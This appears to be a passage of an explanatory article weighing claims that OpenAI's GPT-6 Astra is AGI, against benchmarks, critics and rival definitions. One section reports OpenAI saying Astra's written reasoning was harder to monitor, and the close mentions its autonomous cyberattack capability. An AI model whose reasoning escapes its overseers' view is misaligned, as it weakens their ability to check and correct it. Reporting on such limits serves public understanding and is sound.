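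Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". According to TNW (2026), the rest of his post congratulated OpenAI and mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Both men profit from the belief that such data centres produce AGI. Huang could still be right, but the number of chips used to train a model is not evidence of what it can do.

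Huang had already announced AGI in March, months before Astra, using the podcaster Lex Fridman's definition. Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and asked him when that might happen. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that Huang answered "I think it's now", noted that Fridman hadn't required the company to last, and put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

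The AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold in September. Brockman had come closest earlier in the year, when he considered himself "70 to 80% there" and made a forecast that testers could check. R&D World quotes him telling an interviewer that AGI would still be jagged but would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

### What the critics answered

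Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus's own test came from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. In his first comments on Astra, copied into the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks.

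The tasks vary widely in difficulty. Most adults can follow the plot of a new film and explain it without inventing anything, but three other tasks are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Forrester, a research consultancy, complains that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI. The scoring supports this, because someone who could do everything on the list except those three would score seven and fail. So passing would be impressive evidence of generality, but a system could fail and still be as capable as nearly any human. Forrester adds that Marcus moved the debate to the bet after helping to develop a different standard, the ten-ability definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published.

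Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He predicted that testers would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra could not. Such failures would count against AGI only if AGI means matching people at everything, and most of the definitions in this debate require only "most" tasks.

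Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and using which tools. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either, so her argument supports withholding a verdict more than it supports a negative one.

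### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, compared Astra's published results with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The list runs from Turing's imitation game to the Marcus–Brundage tasks. It includes the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which is based on the jobs people are paid to do. It also includes benchmarks for Atari games, laboratory robots and driverless cars.

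Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the Society separated direct evaluations of Astra from results for earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable test. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath come from direct evaluations. For the imitation game, the Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models, including the experiment with GPT-4.5. The result of that experiment depended so much on the prompt that it would be unwise to assume Astra would repeat it. The Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify saying that Astra had achieved AGI.

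A missing result doesn't mean the system failed the test, as Diario TI also stresses. Some missing results don't matter under some definitions. For example, Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, so the fact that Astra has never made coffee doesn't count against it under their definition. A missing test of long-term learning would be much more serious.

The Society was equally strict about crediting Astra with another model's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise it (translate it into a language that a computer can check) and verify it. The Society therefore did not count the discovery as one of Astra's capabilities, and noted that the proof still needed independent scrutiny.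 Astra's work on formalising the proof does count, and is relevant to one of the Marcus–Brundage tasks, although that task requires a system to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, not one that its own developers selected.

The same rule applies to later models with nearly the same name. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI had abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. By December, the ARC Prize Foundation had scored GPT-6.2 Astra. These models may be improved versions of the same system, but their results can't show that Brockman and Huang were right about the model they discussed in September.

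### Capability, with a population and a pass mark

Astra easily qualifies as AGI by the most generous standards. Blaise Agüera y Arcas still judges AGI by breadth, and he thinks it arrived before Astra. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Chen and colleagues had already judged the models of February 2026 to be AGI, and Astra's results give them no reason to reconsider.

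The evidence is insufficient to show whether Astra reaches "Competent AGI", the level at which a system does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Neither score shows where Astra would rank among people with the relevant skills, because those people would have to take the same test. ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, but it comes from members of the public playing unfamiliar games. A verdict would also need a broader set of tasks and a pass mark announced beforehand.

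Some of the criticism also relies on a higher standard than the critic states. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. He also finds it lacks a creative spark. The second remark describes something missing, but the first doesn't count against a claim of human-level ability, because a human-level system need not do anything a skilled person can't.

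### How Astra reaches its answers

Diario TI reports that when Brockman described AGI in the Stratechery interview, he emphasised a system's behaviour and its ability to learn and adapt, not any particular architecture. His colleague Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that AI is "grown, more than designed" and harder to interpret as a result. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, he also thinks AI can only ever "simulate facets of human behaviour". These views don't necessarily conflict, because a system could have every human ability without working like a human.

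Astra's scores are irrelevant to someone who requires experience or understanding for AGI, as Searle's argument showed. It is easier to investigate whether Astra has general methods. Astra succeeded at games whose rules it had to discover, so it is unlikely to have relied on stored answers, though practice on similar games could have helped. Looking inside the network or testing Astra on very different games could provide stronger evidence.

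Astra's written reasoning may help testers less than that of earlier models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in some evaluations. In the ConceptARC study, researchers could see from the rules the models wrote down that they were doing arithmetic on the colours. If Astra's reasoning reveals less about what it is doing, its inner process will be harder to judge, but that isn't evidence that the process is bad.

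### Learning

Astra's case is strongest on learning efficiency. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, it learned nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games and usually needed fewer moves than people. Astra meets this criterion if it is read narrowly, as learning new games from little experience.

The wider reading requires a system to acquire any skill a person can, and to keep it. Forrester's analysts call Astra an early form of AGI but concede that the learning they observed lasted only for a session. 虎嗅网 similarly notes that the notation Astra invented while exploring unfamiliar environments worked well, but that Astra discarded it afterwards and could not build on it in later tasks. Someone who learned each job quickly but forgot it overnight would do well on a test like ARC-AGI-3 but would be hard to employ. A better test would teach Astra a skill and measure how well it could use that skill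 a month later, without giving it the whole record to reread.

Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, applies a stricter version, and Astra fails it. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, whereas current models are trained on the entire internet and need huge amounts of computing to answer simple questions. Most people would also fail the compactness test, so Bach is describing an ideal of intelligence more than a human level of it. His point about reading is harder to dismiss, because the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't account for training.

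### Work

OpenAI's figures for computer work are good but well short of complete. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a benchmark of automating multi-step workflows. These results seem to fall short of the standard in Brockman's forecast, "almost any" intellectual task done on a computer. The benchmarks may contain harder tasks than most people face at work, so the results don't refute him, but they are weak evidence that AGI is already here.

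OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic work, so a GDPval result would be the most obvious evidence of whether Astra meets that standard. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.4 in March, but EconoTimes (2026) noted on 28 October that OpenAI had reported none for Astra. The omission may have an innocent explanation, but a company with that definition could be expected to publish a result.

Diario TI quotes OpenAI's caution that results in ChatGPT may differ from those in its evaluations, which it ran in research settings or through its programming interface, with different instructions and tools. Some of the most realistic trials involve more than a set of tasks. 虎嗅网 describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI that lost $62,000 in its first four months and fell behind on the rent, and the AI approved staff leave without question. Under the AGI Society's rule, that result would count in judging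 Astra only if Astra had been in charge, but a trial of this kind would reveal errors of judgement that a spreadsheet task can't.

### A position on the path

Forrester rates Astra as "barely competent" AGI. "Competent" is also a level on the DeepMind grid by Morris and colleagues, but Forrester uses different criteria. According to Diario TI, Forrester analysts Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri considered learning, collaboration and building tools. They admit that Astra's collaboration is still unreliable, and their category assumes close supervision. None of this shows that Astra matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, so the rating can't be read as a level on the DeepMind grid. The ten-faculty profile proposed by Burnell and colleagues would also need this missing comparison with human performance.

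Astra's position relative to other models is easier to give. Tom's Hardware reports that on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra was about level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which still held first place. This is a problem for the view that AGI arrived with Astra in particular. If the index fairly summarizes general ability, Fable 5.1 has as good a claim to be AGI, yet neither Brockman nor Huang made that claim for it.

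### One claim, several families of definition

A few months before Astra, Aguilera Briones carried out a similar exercise on paper in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). He tested a deliberately strong claim, that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition, grouped by what each counts as an achievement. He added a sixth position, that the term AGI is unfit for a yes-or-no verdict.

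| Kind of definition | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI |
| Levels of performance and generality | Not established |
| Profile of mental abilities | Not established |
| Efficiency in learning skills | Not established |
| Economic work | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces labour |
| Rejection of AGI as a category | No verdict |

The claim held only under the first family of criteria. Aguilera Briones traces its appeal to a mismatch between two phrases. Hendrycks and colleagues use the "well-educated adult" as a demanding comparison for a whole profile of abilities, while "many cognitive tasks" is a much easier condition to meet. Someone who hears the two together may think the system has passed the harder test.

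The exercise shows that one claim can get different verdicts under definitions that people actually use, but not how often this happens. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, grouped them and did all the scoring himself, and he says others need to repeat the work before anyone treats the framework as validated. His evidence came from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's results would weaken the case for "not established" under learning efficiency more than anywhere else.

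Another part of his DAF-AGI framework suits the September claims better. It records, for any definition, who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise the threshold. Huang sells the chips, Brockman helps to run the company that made the model, and the independent panel that might have checked a declaration disappeared with the old Microsoft contract. Neither man gave a definition, so there is nothing for anyone else to apply.

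虎嗅网 goes further and argues that the disagreement itself shows that Astra isn't AGI, because the dispute would have ended if a system had really crossed the threshold. This would follow if everyone were looking for the same threshold. But Aguilera Briones expects that better systems alone won't end the argument, because people are measuring different things, and the chatbots of 2023 are evidence for his view.

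### Where the criteria pull against each other

Some of these disagreements would remain even with perfect tests, because improving a test by one criterion can make it worse by another. Realistic tests, for example, make it hard to isolate an ability. Astra's 41.4 percent on AutomationBench measures something employers care about, but it doesn't show whether Astra misread a screen, forgot an instruction or planned badly. On ARC-AGI-3, the foundation could change how the model carried its work forward and see how much difference that made. This was possible because the games are closed and behave the same way every time, but those same features make success at them weak evidence about office work. Testers can rerun a failed workflow with one change, such as supplying perfect notes, but that makes the test less like the job.

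Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because judging the whole system conflicts with comparing systems fairly. Live Science described the adapter behind the higher score as inaccessible to rival developers. That complaint was weaker by December, because ARC Prize had also tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon with an adapter. But the test can no longer rank systems once several of them score close to 100, whereas the December results on the Standard harness still separated the leaders. TNW reports that ARC Prize will publish both kinds of score, which is sensible, although anyone who wants a single number still has to choose between them.

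Turning a gradual measure into a yes or no requires an extra decision. Brockman's statement was about a period, but it became an announcement because "AGI era" sounds like one. Forrester turned a position on a scale into the headline that AGI has arrived by deciding that its lowest form of competence was enough. Someone with the same evidence could place the line one step higher and write the opposite headline. Musser suggests that people draw a precise line only when they "have decided enough is enough".

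OpenAI did make one yes-or-no decision about Astra that had consequences, but it didn't depend on whether the model was AGI. The company classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them largely by itself. Business Standard reports that OpenAI then restricted the most dangerous of these capabilities to a small group of vetted users.
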